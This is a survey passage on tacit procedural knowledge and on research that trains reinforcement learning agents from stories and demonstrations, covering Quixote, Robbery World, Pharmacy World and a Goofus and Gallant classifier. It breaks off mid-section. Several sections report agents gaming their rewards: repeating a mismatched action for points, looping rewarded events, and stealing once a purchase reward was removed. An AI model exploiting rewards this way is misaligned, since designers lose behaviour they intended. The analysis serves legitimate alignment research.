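# Learning tacit procedural knowledge from stories and demonstrations to guide reinforcement learning agents

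## Tacit knowledge, stories, demonstrations and reinforcement learning

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Much of it is procedural, meaning knowledge of how to do something rather than knowledge of facts. People pass it on by working together, demonstrating tasks, and telling stories about them. Artificial intelligence researchers have used demonstrations and stories to teach reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn a task by trying actions and collecting rewards. Their experiments began with characters in small simulated worlds and have since extended to large language models.

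### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser. It was small and fairly cheap, with parts costing between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories learned to make one. Harry Collins, a sociologist, interviewed their staff from the summer of 1971, and later the staff of the North American laboratories that had helped them.

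Collins found nobody who had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several people had tried, at a time when about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that he mapped involved somebody going to work at the laboratory that already had the laser. Visits often failed too, and the visitors made further visits.

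Part of the trouble was that the people with working lasers did not know why they worked. One design needed electrodes shaped to a set of equations, and visitors to the laboratory that supplied the equations came away thinking the machining had to be very precise, which one laboratory found impossible. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. A scientist from the Canadian laboratory examined someone else's laser and recognised from experience that its success depended on an electrical property of the transformer that everyone then thought insignificant. A different British group built what they believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it did not work.

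Ordinary secrecy accounts for some of this. The universities were competing, and their scientists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A much fuller article later appeared, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to build from it as Collins wrote. It began by phoning the authors, then switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite. The study therefore does not prove, and Collins does not claim, that nobody could ever write adequate instructions. Secrecy explains the failure of middlemen less well. Every laboratory that taught another had built a working laser, and Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made one.

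Collins admits that the laser, being new, was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) reports a second case, in which Western scientists first managed to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire (roughly, how long a crystal keeps ringing) only some twenty years after the originals. Collins attributes part of the delay to gaps in tacit knowledge.

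### Knowing how and knowing that

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is that most people can recognize a face they know among a million others, but few can say how.

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had already made the stronger argument that no collection of facts, however large, adds up to a skill. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and recites them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Someone who thinks skill consists of knowing truths might reply that the opponent did not really know the maxims, or did not have them in mind at the right moment. Ryle answers that even if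 the right maxim came to mind at the right moment, the opponent might not see that it applied, or how to apply it. Applying a maxim can itself be done well or badly. If doing it well required a further maxim about application, that maxim would need applying too, and so on without end.

Ryle also considers whether the skilled chess player knows the maxims "implicitly". He thinks this only relabels the problem, because someone could have all that implicit knowledge and still play foolishly. Ryle does not say that skills are beyond description, and here he and Polanyi differ in emphasis. People often extract rules from practice, as in cookery books, and these rules help learners, but they come after the practice they describe. Someone might be able to describe a cook's skill completely, but reading the description would not make anyone a cook.

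Ryle also distinguishes drill, which produces habits that run without thought, as in a circus seal, from training, which produces someone who can judge their own performance, spot mistakes and cope with cases the teacher never covered. We can look for this difference in an artificial agent by putting it in situations that its examples did not include. Ryle extends his argument to conduct as well. People show that they know how to behave by behaving well, just as cooks show their skill in the food, and they may have this ability without being any good at giving moral advice. If he is right, a list of principles is an incomplete way of teaching values, and examples of good behaviour may supply some of what the list lacks.

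Philosophers still argue about the distinction. Dougherty, in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, dates the debate from Ryle's address. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, which reuses Ryle's title, questions whether there are two types of knowledge at all. The practical point holds either way, since the laser builders had the papers but could not build the laser.

### What stories leave out

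Apprenticeship is the obvious way to pass on tacit knowledge, but a master isn't always available. In the 1980s, Xerox's photocopier technicians usually worked alone in customers' offices, on machines that each had their own quirks. The company gave them step-by-step repair guides. Its official position, according to Orr and Crowfoot (1992) in *Design by Anecdote*, was that a technician needed only to be able to read and use hand tools. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre, spent long periods watching what the technicians actually did.

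The guides worked like decision trees that led to a single faulty part. *The User-Developer Convergence*, a study of software developers that draws on Orr, explains that the guides failed when a machine had several faults at once or an undocumented one. Two technicians at the machine would then trade stories of similar breakdowns until they had an account that explained the symptoms. They also told stories afterwards, over lunch, to colleagues who had not been there. Orr concluded, in a passage that Books in Progress quotes, that these stories were the technicians' main way of keeping up with how the machines behaved in the field.

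Orr and Crowfoot explain that a story, unlike a bulletin listing the fault and the fix, joins the fact to the circumstances in which somebody learned it. Those circumstances help convince the listener that the fact is true. They also show its limits, because the listener can compare the machine and customer in the story with the ones in front of them and decide whether the lesson applies.

A story can be very short and still do this, provided that the listener has the right background. At a meeting about how to help the technicians, a Xerox district manager said only that the man who had come to mend his furnace carried a radio and talked on it all day with colleagues who were mending furnaces elsewhere. The others at the meeting knew that copier repair was also solitary technical work on other people's premises, and that technicians relied on one another's experience, so they filled in the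 rest and began planning a trial of radios.

But listeners with different backgrounds fill in different things. When Orr went to find out what the technicians thought of the radios, they first saw them as a substitute for the telephone, which would spare them from borrowing the customer's line. The people at the meeting had liked the idea of technicians talking to one another all day, but the technicians mentioned that second, if at all. Orr relied on watching and listening, which is a good way to find out what people use stories for but a harder way to learn how much the stories improved repairs.

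In *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017) coded 89 stories from seven foraging societies and classed about 70% as being about social behaviour, which gives a rough measure of how many stories teach conduct. They also studied the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, and three elders told them four stories over three nights. In one, the sun (male) and the moon (female) fight over who should light the sky, find that they are equally strong, and agree to split the work into day and night. All the characters in the four stories were animals, giants or heavenly bodies, so listeners had to work out how the stories applied to people.

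They also asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers, and had 290 adults play a game in which each could keep a resource or share any part of it. Camps with more good storytellers shared more, with a rise of one percentage point in nominations associated with a rise of 2.2 points in the amount given away. When people named whom they would like to live with, skilled storytellers had about twice the odds of being chosen, a larger advantage than a reputation for fishing gave. Smith and colleagues call these findings largely correlational, and the cause could run the other way if friendly camps have more evenings for telling stories.

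A teller who relies on the listener to work out the lesson also risks being misunderstood. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives the example of Aesop's ant, who works all summer and refuses to feed the idle grasshopper. One reader concludes that hard work pays off, another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper collected 588 morals written by people in 14 language groups for the same set of plot summaries, and compared them with morals from language models. The models' answers were sensible and people liked them, but they varied much less across languages and drew on a narrower set of values. A language model asked for a story's lesson will therefore tend to give a common one, which may not be the one the teller meant.

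### Reinforcement learning, from bed to office

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) applies the claim that stories carry tacit procedural knowledge to machine learning, by rewarding an agent for matching a single story.

Suppose an agent's task is to get to work in the morning. At any moment the agent is in some *state*, such as being in the bedroom, undressed and hungry, with the car keys on the table. It picks an *action*, such as going through a door or picking up the keys. The environment then puts it in a new state and gives it a *reward*, which is a number and is often zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The agent learns by making many attempts and adjusting its policy to collect more reward over the whole attempt.

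Rewards that come later count for less. The designer sets a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1, and the quantity that the agent tries to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. Researchers usually describe the whole arrangement as a Markov decision process, which Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, set out as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. They train their agent with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. The learned policy is then to take whichever action has the highest estimate.

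Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 10 for arriving at the office and nothing for anything else, with γ at 0.9. One policy is to walk out of the house, get into the car and drive, which takes three actions and makes the reward worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. A second policy is to shower, dress and eat breakfast first, which takes six actions and makes the reward worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. Training will favour the first policy, so the agent will arrive at work without having showered, dressed or eaten. The learning is working correctly, but the designer rewarded only arrival, and each preparatory step lowers the discounted value of that reward.

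The usual fix is *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to those of the task to steer what the agent learns. If the designer gives a reward of 1 each for the shower, the clothes and the breakfast, the civilised policy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 5.9, about 8.6, and becomes the best policy. But if *every* shower earns a reward of 1, showering forever is better, because it is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Harrison and Riedl had to guard against such loops, since stories are full of repeatable events like going in and out of buildings.

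Even a careful designer would struggle to list every rule the agent should follow, such as locking the door, not taking the neighbour's car, and not driving across the lawn. Most people could extend that list for an hour without finishing it, and would notice many of the rules only after seeing an agent break them.

### Showing and telling compared

A designer can instead give examples. The more familiar method is a *demonstration*, in which a person does the task and the computer records the *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. A demonstration of the morning routine contains every step, including the walk from bed to bathroom. The agent can perform each step because the person normally works in the agent's own environment or one very like it. This makes demonstrations easy to learn from, but they are sometimes awkward to get because the demonstrator has to know the agent's world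 and be able to operate in it. Harrison and Riedl count this as a drawback for authors who are not programmers.

A story is easier to provide than a demonstration. "I had a shower and a coffee, got dressed and drove to work" is a good story, and anyone can write it without having seen the agent's house. It omits the walk to the bathroom because everybody knows about that. It mentions coffee, but there may be none in the house, so the agent couldn't carry out that part. The writer may imagine a bathroom upstairs, while the agent's is south of the bedroom.

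A recording shows events in one order, but not which parts of that order matter. Showering has to come before dressing, for example, whereas the coffee could come at almost any point. Different storytellers may put the same events in different orders and all be right. Harrison and Riedl also point out that an event in a story may depend on something that happened long before, which is hard to reconcile with the Markov assumption.

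The laser builders' experience suggests that showing everything can make the important parts hard to find. Visitors could stand in front of a working laser and still miss what made it work, because only a few of its hundreds of features counted. A recording has the same weakness. A storyteller, however, has already chosen what to mention, and that choice is a clue to what matters.

Because a demonstration consists of the agent's own states and actions, a program can learn from it almost directly. *Behaviour cloning* treats each recorded state as a question and the action the demonstrator took there as the correct answer. It then uses supervised learning, which fits a model to questions with known answers, to produce a policy that imitates the demonstrator's choices. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing. Neither method works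 on a story without some translation, since its sentences are not actions in the agent's world. Even after translation, the agent still has to discover the steps the story leaves out by trial and error.

### Where the lesson goes in

Researchers have built knowledge from stories and demonstrations into agents in four places. One is the reward. The agent is rewarded for carrying out the events of a story and finds its own way from one to the next. Story events that are impossible in its world earn nothing. Another is a separate model that has learned from examples to tell proper behaviour from improper, and that scores the agent's actions as it goes. This model can score actions that appear in none of the examples, but those scores may be wrong.

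Tacit knowledge can also be built into the agent's starting policy. The agent first learns to imitate people, usually through behaviour cloning, and then trains with reinforcement learning. This avoids a long early period of random action, which in a large environment might never lead to a reward. How much of the human behaviour remains after enough training depends on whether the reward favours it.

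Developers can also add stories, unaltered, to the text on which they train a language model. No one has to match sentences to actions, because a language model's actions are themselves text. The model may learn from such a story how a certain kind of character behaves, but it is harder to establish whether the model will then behave like that character.

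## Quixote: a reward function built from sixty stories of a bank robbery

Harrison and Riedl's system, Quixote, uses a set of stories about one task to work out which actions in an agent's world should earn reward. The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error. The name comes from Cervantes' hero, who, as Riedl put it in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, read medieval literature and decided to be a knight.

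Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, then computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wanted people who cannot program to be able to train believable video game characters by telling stories. They tested the idea with stories of a bank robbery.

### From sixty stories to 350,000 plots

Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues had already collected the stories for *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013). They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to describe how they thought a bank robbery would go. The characters were John the robber and Sally the bank teller, and the workers had to write simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. In one of the 60 stories, John enters the bank, shows Sally his gun and demands the money. Sally hands it over and calls the police after he leaves. The police catch him, and he is convicted.

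Newspaper stories about bank robberies are plentiful but would have been a worse source. Riedl (2016) explains in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that people leave out whatever they expect their audience to know, so a news report contains only what made that robbery unusual. A program could read thousands of these reports without learning what most robberies have in common. Someone asked to describe an ordinary robbery will include the ordinary parts, such as walking up to the teller.

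The 60 stories still differ in wording and order, and some contain mistakes or skip steps. Scheherazade, a program Riedl's group had built to write stories, first groups sentences that mean roughly the same thing, so "John showed Sally his gun" and "John pointed a gun at Sally" might be grouped together. It treats each group as an *event* and discards any sentence that fits no group. It then uses the stories to infer which events must come before others.

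The result is a *plot graph*, a diagram of events with arrows showing which must come before others. It also marks events that a story may omit and pairs of events that cannot both happen. Li and colleagues generated new stories by choosing sequences of events that followed the graph's rules. In their evaluation, these stories were about as good as simple stories written by untrained people.

The graph gave Quixote about 350,000 cleaned plots, most of which differ from one another only in the order of a few events. Even nine events that could happen in any order would give 362,880 arrangements. The workers had written almost none of the plots that Quixote used. They supplied the events and some evidence about their order, and the program inferred which other versions would be equally good.

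### Matching events to actions

The agent acts in Robbery World, a small simulation with two locations, inside and outside the bank. John, Sally and the police can move between them, hand things over, show or fire a gun, open the cash register and so on, for a total of 97 possible actions. A single policy chooses every character's actions, one at a time, so the agent is more like a director than a robber. It can make the police arrive as well as make John pull out a gun.

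The storytellers knew nothing about these 97 actions, so Quixote has to find which of them, if any, corresponds to each event in the plots. Every action has a short label in English. Quixote uses word2vec, a method that gives each word a list of numbers (a vector) based on the company it keeps in a large body of text, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. It adds up the vectors of the words in a sentence and does the same for the action's label. It then measures how nearly the two sums point in the same direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means exactly the same direction, and 0 means no relation. The similarity between an event E and an action A is the average over the event's n sentences:

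sim(E, A) = [cos(e₁, A) + cos(e₂, A) + … + cos(eₙ, A)] / n

If an event has three sentences whose cosines with an action are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, its similarity to the action is their average, 0.8. Harrison and Riedl set a threshold, and any action whose similarity is above it counts as a way to carry out the event. If no action matches an event, Quixote removes that event from every plot. It would remove John's conviction, for example, because Robbery World has no courts.

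This way of comparing sentences is crude because a sum of word vectors doesn't depend on word order. "John gives Sally the money" and "Sally gives John the money" have identical vectors, though only one describes a robbery.

### A tree that remembers the story so far

Quixote then merges the remaining plots into a *trajectory tree*. It follows each plot down from the root, one event at a time, adding a branch wherever the next event doesn't already have one.

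Suppose that in one plot John enters, shows his gun, takes the money and leaves, and that in another he hands over a note instead of showing his gun. The tree starts with "John enters", which splits into "shows gun" and "hands over note". "Takes money" appears twice, once after each of these, because the tree also records the events that led to it.

The agent's state includes the condition of the world (who is where, and who has the money) and its position in the tree, which records the story events that have already happened. An action earns a reward only if it matches one of the next events in the tree, and the agent then moves to that event.

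Without the tree, the agent could get stuck in a loop, like the agent that showered forever. Suppose entering and leaving the bank each earned 1.6 points every time, with the paper's discount factor of 0.9. An agent that walked in and out forever would collect 1.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 16 points. Twelve events worth 1.6 each, on consecutive moves, would total only about 11.5, and no finite story at that rate could reach 16. With the tree, entering the bank a second time earns nothing unless the plot requires it.

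The tree also handles events that depend on something much earlier, because the agent's state now includes the story so far. But the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of events in the tree, because the agent has to learn what to do at each one.

### How far the agent will go for an event

An action that advances the plot earns 2 times its similarity to the event, and every other action earns −1. Harrison and Riedl say they chose these values because the results were acceptable in practice.

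Suppose the next event matches an action with similarity 0.8, so that it earns 1.6, but the agent has to make two filler moves first. At a discount of 0.9 the sequence is worth

−1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 1.6 ≈ −0.60

It would be worth 0.44 with one filler move and 1.6 with none. Even a perfect match, worth 2 points, would not make up for two filler moves by itself.

But the agent may still make the detour, because it can lose points by doing other things too. Every idle action loses a point, and the scene continues until John escapes with the money, the police arrest him or somebody kills him. The quickest ending is for the police to arrive and arrest John, which loses 1.9 points if neither action advances the plot. An agent that made the two-move detour first and then brought in the police would finish on about −1.99, which is slightly worse. But if the event led straight to another one worth 1.6,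 those four actions would be worth about 0.56, and the detour would be worthwhile.

The agent will therefore take extra steps to reach a promising sequence of story events, but seldom to reach a single event. Given thousands of plots, it will tend to choose one whose events it can carry out in quick succession. The number of people who told the story that way doesn't matter, because the reward in Robbery World depends only on how well the wording of an event matches the label of an action.

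Harrison and Riedl trained the agent with Q-learning for 500,000 episodes, each a complete run through the scene. At first the agent picked a random action 80% of the time, which let it find rewards by chance, and this share fell during training. After each action, the program moved its estimate of that action's value halfway towards the sum of the reward just received and 0.9 times the best estimate for the next state. Over many updates, a reward several moves away raised the value of the filler moves that led to it, so the storytellers didn't have to mention those moves.

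### What the agents did

Harrison and Riedl first trained two agents without any stories. One earned a reward whenever the scene ended, and it had the police arrest John before he had taken anything. The other earned a reward only if John left with the money, and it had him walk in, open the cash register, take the money and walk out without dealing with Sally.

Both agents acted in line with their rewards, but neither scene resembles a bank robbery. The workers probably never thought of "the robber has to deal with somebody" as a rule, but in every story John interacts with Sally or the police. This is the experiment's best evidence that stories contain knowledge their tellers do not state.

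When the reward came from the stories and events were matched to actions by hand, the agent acted out one of the plots. The researchers then used word vectors to match events to actions, at three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Plots left | Events in the tree | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Staged a robbery with no police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as it did with hand matching |
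| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Had John show Sally the gun for many different events |

At a threshold of 0.8, the police disappeared from the plots because none of their actions matched the story events about them closely enough. Losing so many events made most of the 350,000 plots identical, leaving only three. Peng and colleagues later showed that an agent can learn from a single story, so a small corpus does not prevent learning, but these three plots left out the police, whom the storytellers had included.

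At 0.7, Quixote found no match for Sally taking the money out of the register or for the police arriving, but the agent still included both. It had learned to fill them in without a reward, as steps toward events that did earn one. Harrison and Riedl had hoped for this because the stories were bound to have gaps.

With the matching threshold at 0.6, Quixote matched events to unrelated actions. Nothing in Robbery World corresponds to "John sees Sally", for instance, but some action scored above the threshold, so Quixote treated it as a match. As a result, the agent collected rewards for many different events when John showed Sally the gun. The tree could not prevent this because it only stops the agent from collecting a reward twice for the same event.

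The reward values also favour this behaviour. An immediate bad match at 0.6 earns at least 1.2 points, while a perfect match that needs one filler move first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2, or 0.8. The agent therefore earns more by waving the gun again than by taking one step towards what the storyteller meant.

### A test that every policy passed

Harrison and Riedl judged the agents by *consistency*. A policy is consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot in the training corpus. The two agents trained without stories failed, and all four trained with stories passed, including the one that kept showing the gun.

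The test uses the same matches as the reward, so once Quixote has matched "John sees Sally" to showing the gun, showing the gun counts as seeing Sally in both. Similarly, the plots left at a threshold of 0.8 contained no police, so a robbery without police was consistent with them. The test shows that training worked, since the agent found a path through the tree and followed it, but it cannot detect whether the tree or its connection to the world misrepresents the stories.

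Harrison and Riedl say that most people would probably find the gun-showing unnatural. They should have compared the behaviour with the original 60 stories, or shown it to people who had not seen the matches. They did show people their results in a companion study about an innocent errand.

### Sending a robot to the pharmacy

Georgia Tech's press statement *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could wait in line and pay, or it could rob the pharmacy and run. Everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016) explains why the robot would choose robbery. It gets a large reward for obtaining the prescription and a small penalty for each action, so it robs the pharmacy for the same reason that the agent in the morning routine skipped its shower.

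Harrison and Riedl, with Siddhartha Banerjee, built this errand as a simulation called Pharmacy World. It has a house, where the agent starts, a bank, a clinic, a doctor's office and a pharmacy. The agent can steal, but to buy drugs it needs money, and to buy the strong ones, which are better, it also needs a prescription. A medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time.

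They wrote the 213 stories themselves this time and matched the events to actions by hand. The tree had 827 nodes. Each event was now worth 10 points multiplied by the share of stories that included it, so more common events were worth more. The agent still lost a point for every other step.

The trained agent went to the clinic, the bank and the pharmacy, paid for the strong drugs and took them home. When the first examination failed, it tried the doctor's office after the bank. When both examinations failed, it bought the weak drugs.

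The researchers then showed 83 people pairs of replays and asked which agent seemed more humanlike. Each pair showed Quixote's agent and either a baseline, which earned a reward only for coming home with drugs, or an agent that copied what at least two of three human players had done. In 108 comparisons with the baseline, viewers chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the baseline 20 times. In 91 comparisons with the copying agent, they chose Quixote's agent 14 times and the copying agent 42 times, and called the rest equal.

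These judgements are noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote's agent and the human copy did exactly the same things, but in 12 of 33 comparisons the viewer still thought one was more humanlike. When the examination failed, the two agents behaved differently. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, whereas Quixote's agent fetched the money in between because it was on the way. The agent still performed every story event, but viewers seem to have noticed that it ordered them for efficiency.

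In the most informative experiment, Harrison and Riedl removed one event at a time from the tree, as if Quixote had failed to match it to an action, and retrained the agent. Most removals did no harm, but the agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing the money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs.

It did so because each of those things had a dishonest alternative that took fewer steps. To buy something in Pharmacy World, the agent has to ask for it first, but it can steal the item by picking it up and leaving. The reward for buying had made the extra step worthwhile, and without that reward the agent went back to stealing. The same thing happened when the word vectors matched "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, unless the reward for purchasing was large enough to outweigh the extra step.

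So the agent had acquired no objection to theft that it could rely on. *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* reproduces a comment by Riedl that Quixote "simply prefers to not steal" after imitating its stories, and has not learned the lesson "do not steal". A person who had learned that lesson from stories about paying for medicine would still apply it if one of the stories went missing. In Ryle's terms, the agent had been drilled, though flexibly enough that it could fill in missing steps.

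In *Designing a Moral Machine*, Keats reports that Riedl later used crowd-written stories about the pharmacy and claimed a success rate above 90%. The agent sometimes stole medicine when the need was urgent and it could not pay, which Keats compares to Robin Hood and to the human ability to break rules for a higher purpose. The comparison seems generous, because an agent that can't pay can't collect the reward for paying, so theft might just be the highest-scoring option left. Testing whether the agent still stole when the need was trivial would help distinguish the two explanations.

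### What the stories taught

Riedl and Harrison make a much larger claim for the method in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016). They argue that an agent has to learn values because programmers cannot list every one it would need. They hypothesize that it could do so by reading stories, which carry the "values tacitly held by the culture" that produced them.

Riedl explains in his own paper that humanity has no user manual to scan into a computer, but it does have stories, whose characters act out the customs of their culture whether they are eating at a restaurant or saving the world. A novelist may have characters pay a restaurant bill because people do, without intending a lesson in manners. An agent rewarded for behaving like those characters would learn the custom even though nobody had stated it. Riedl calls this *machine enculturation*.

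The pharmacy work gives the idea some support, though on a small scale and with stories that the researchers wrote for the purpose. The bank robbery is harder to reconcile with it, because the agent learned to rob a bank from sixty people's descriptions of how to do it. According to Georgia Tech's statement, Quixote rewards an agent for acting like the protagonist of a story and not the antagonist, but the protagonist of these stories is an armed robber. The reward rule also contains nothing about protagonists. John earns points for threatening Sally, and the police earn points on the same terms for arresting him.

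In Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016), Riedl explains that the method works because people who tell even very simple stories tend to tell the computer "what should happen", and their characters stand in line, are polite and don't steal. The difficulty is that "should" can mean that something is right or only that we would expect it. The two meanings usually agree for a trip to the pharmacy, because most people expect customers to behave properly. They differ for a robbery, where the workers wrote down what they would expect of a robber and Quixote turned those expectations into rewards.

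The robbery stories may also have contained some moral judgement. In the sample story John is convicted, and a reader could easily conclude that crime doesn't pay. But Quixote could not use the conviction, the story's clearest expression of disapproval, because Robbery World had no matching action. At a threshold of 0.8, the police disappeared as well.

None of this is a defect in a game, where players want a bank robber to rob the bank in a recognisable way, and Harrison and Riedl claim only believable behaviour for Robbery World. It matters for the claim about values, because the same procedure produced both the honest customer and the armed robber, and whoever chose the topic determined which one it produced.

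One reply is to choose the stories carefully, but Riedl dislikes this solution. In Vice's *If We Don't Want AI to Be Evil*, he says that a curator claims to know better than the whole of society what is right, and that a system should have everything from the Bible to science fiction so that it can find the average behaviour. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Vice also interviewed, thinks filtering is unavoidable because someone building such a system has to make judgements at every point. The history of Quixote supports Moreno, since Riedl's group chose the topics, instructed the storytellers and wrote the pharmacy stories themselves.

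Riedl's preference for the average also conflicts with his own observation, made about newspapers, that nearly all stories interesting enough to tell are outliers. This is why he needed workers to write dull ones. A library of all stories would contain many murders and very few people paying for cough medicine. His partial answer is that a story about something going wrong lets the reader infer what normally happens. Human readers do this easily, but Quixote could not, because it rewarded the events in the stories and had no way to reward their opposites.

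More stories would smooth out the quirks of individual tellers, but they would still describe a robbery. Quixote had no sign of whether the tellers approved of what they described. Some stories include such a sign, as in the children's comic *Goofus and Gallant*, where one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well.

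## Goofus and Gallant: a children's comic as a judge of proper behaviour

*Goofus and Gallant* has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1946. It shows the two boys in everyday situations to teach young readers the difference between good and bad behaviour. Harrison, Riedl and two colleagues used the comic to train a *normative prior*, a model that predicts whether a described action is socially proper. They then used its predictions to guide reinforcement learning agents.

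### Sentences that come with their labels

In the comic, Gallant always acts properly and Goofus never does, so it can be used to train a classifier without people having to judge each example. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and labelled each by the boy it described. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, as Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. Otherwise a program could classify every sentence correctly by looking for the word "Gallant".

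Unlike the stories that Quixote learned from, the comic also includes hundreds of examples of what not to do, labelled as such.

Frazier's team trained several classifiers on these sentences, including one based on BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text. Given a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing", the BERT classifier produced one score for how proper the action looked and another for how improper, then chose the label with the higher score.

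BERT classified about 90.8% of the comic's test sentences correctly, compared with 81.8% for people. It could have done this without understanding manners better than people do. The labels record which boy did something, and a program trained on hundreds of panels may have learned the comic's habits of phrasing, which people new to the comic would not know.

The 2025 paper reports a higher accuracy for BERT, 94%, compared with 62% for a program that detects whether a text is positive or negative in tone. BERT must therefore have learned more than tone. But when Al Nahian and colleagues used only the panels that also had usable pictures, BERT's accuracy on the text fell to 73%. It had 655 training sentences instead of 832, which seems too small a difference to explain the fall. The cause is unclear, but the high scores may depend on which panels the researchers include.

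For an agent, the classifier has to work on sentences from outside the comic. Frazier and colleagues tested it without further training on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for writers, and on science fiction, and its accuracy was 74.1% and 73.1%. The precision and recall figures imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* test sentences had the same label, so always giving that label would have done as well. The team's later paper on agents reports 83% and 85% for the two tests, which doesn't match the tables in the original paper.

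### Two rewards, or one reward and a second opinion

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used the classifier to train a reinforcement learning agent. The agent gets a reward from its environment for doing its task, such as stamping forms in a post office, and a separate signal from the classifier about whether its actions are proper. The task designer can then reward only the stamping and rely on the classifier's signal to encourage proper behaviour.

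They built their worlds with TextWorld, a toolkit for making text adventure games. At each step the agent chooses from a list of commands such as "go west" or "eat carrot". These commands are too short to judge, so 50 crowd workers wrote sentences describing someone carrying them out. One worker turned "eat carrot" into "He ate the carrot but it was gross." Each action had three descriptions, and whenever the agent acted, the program picked one at random for the classifier to score.

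The agent has two neural networks. The *actor* gives each available action a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick an action at random. The *critic* estimates how much reward to expect, and training raises the scores of actions that turn out better than the critic estimated.

Suppose the classifier gives a description a proper score P and an improper score I. The team tried three ways of using them:

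- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by P.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by (P − I), which makes the reward negative if the action looks more improper than proper.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone and multiplies the actor's score for each action by (P − I) before the program draws one.

Only GG-shaped is *policy shaping* in the strict sense, where a second source of advice adjusts the agent's choice of action and the task reward stays unchanged. The other two change the reward.

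Suppose a superhero needs information from an informant, which earns a task reward of 1. He can beat it out of the man now, or do him a favour and then ask, which takes one more step. Suppose also that the classifier gives the beating P = 0.4 and I = 0.9, and gives both the favour and the question P = 1.2 and I = 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| Agent | Beat the informant | Do a favour, then ask |
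|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 0.9 |
| GG-pos | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 |
| GG-mix | 1 × (0.4 − 0.9) = −0.5 | 0.9 × (1.2 − 0.2) = 0.9 |

The agent with only a task reward will learn to use violence, and the other two will learn to be polite. The favour earns nothing, because multiplying a task reward of zero by any score still gives zero. This stops the agent from collecting points by doing favours forever, but it also means neither method rewards kindness unrelated to the task.

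GG-shaped changes the agent's choice of action directly. Suppose the actor has learned that violence is quicker and scores the beating 2.0 and the favour 1.5. Without the classifier, the agent would choose violence 62% of the time. Multiplying the scores by (P − I) changes them to −1.0 and 1.5, which lowers that to 8%.

This formula can fail when the actor's scores are negative. The original probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so subtracting 3 from both, to give −1.0 and −1.5, would still make the agent choose violence 62% of the time. But multiplying these scores by the classifier's verdicts gives 0.5 for the beating, because both numbers are negative, and −1.5 for the favour. The agent then chooses violence 88% of the time. Nothing in the formula keeps the actor's scores above zero, although training might teach the actor to avoid the problem.

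### A playground, a bank and a post office

Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues tested these agents in three small worlds, against a baseline agent that received only the task reward. They trained each agent five times and averaged the results.

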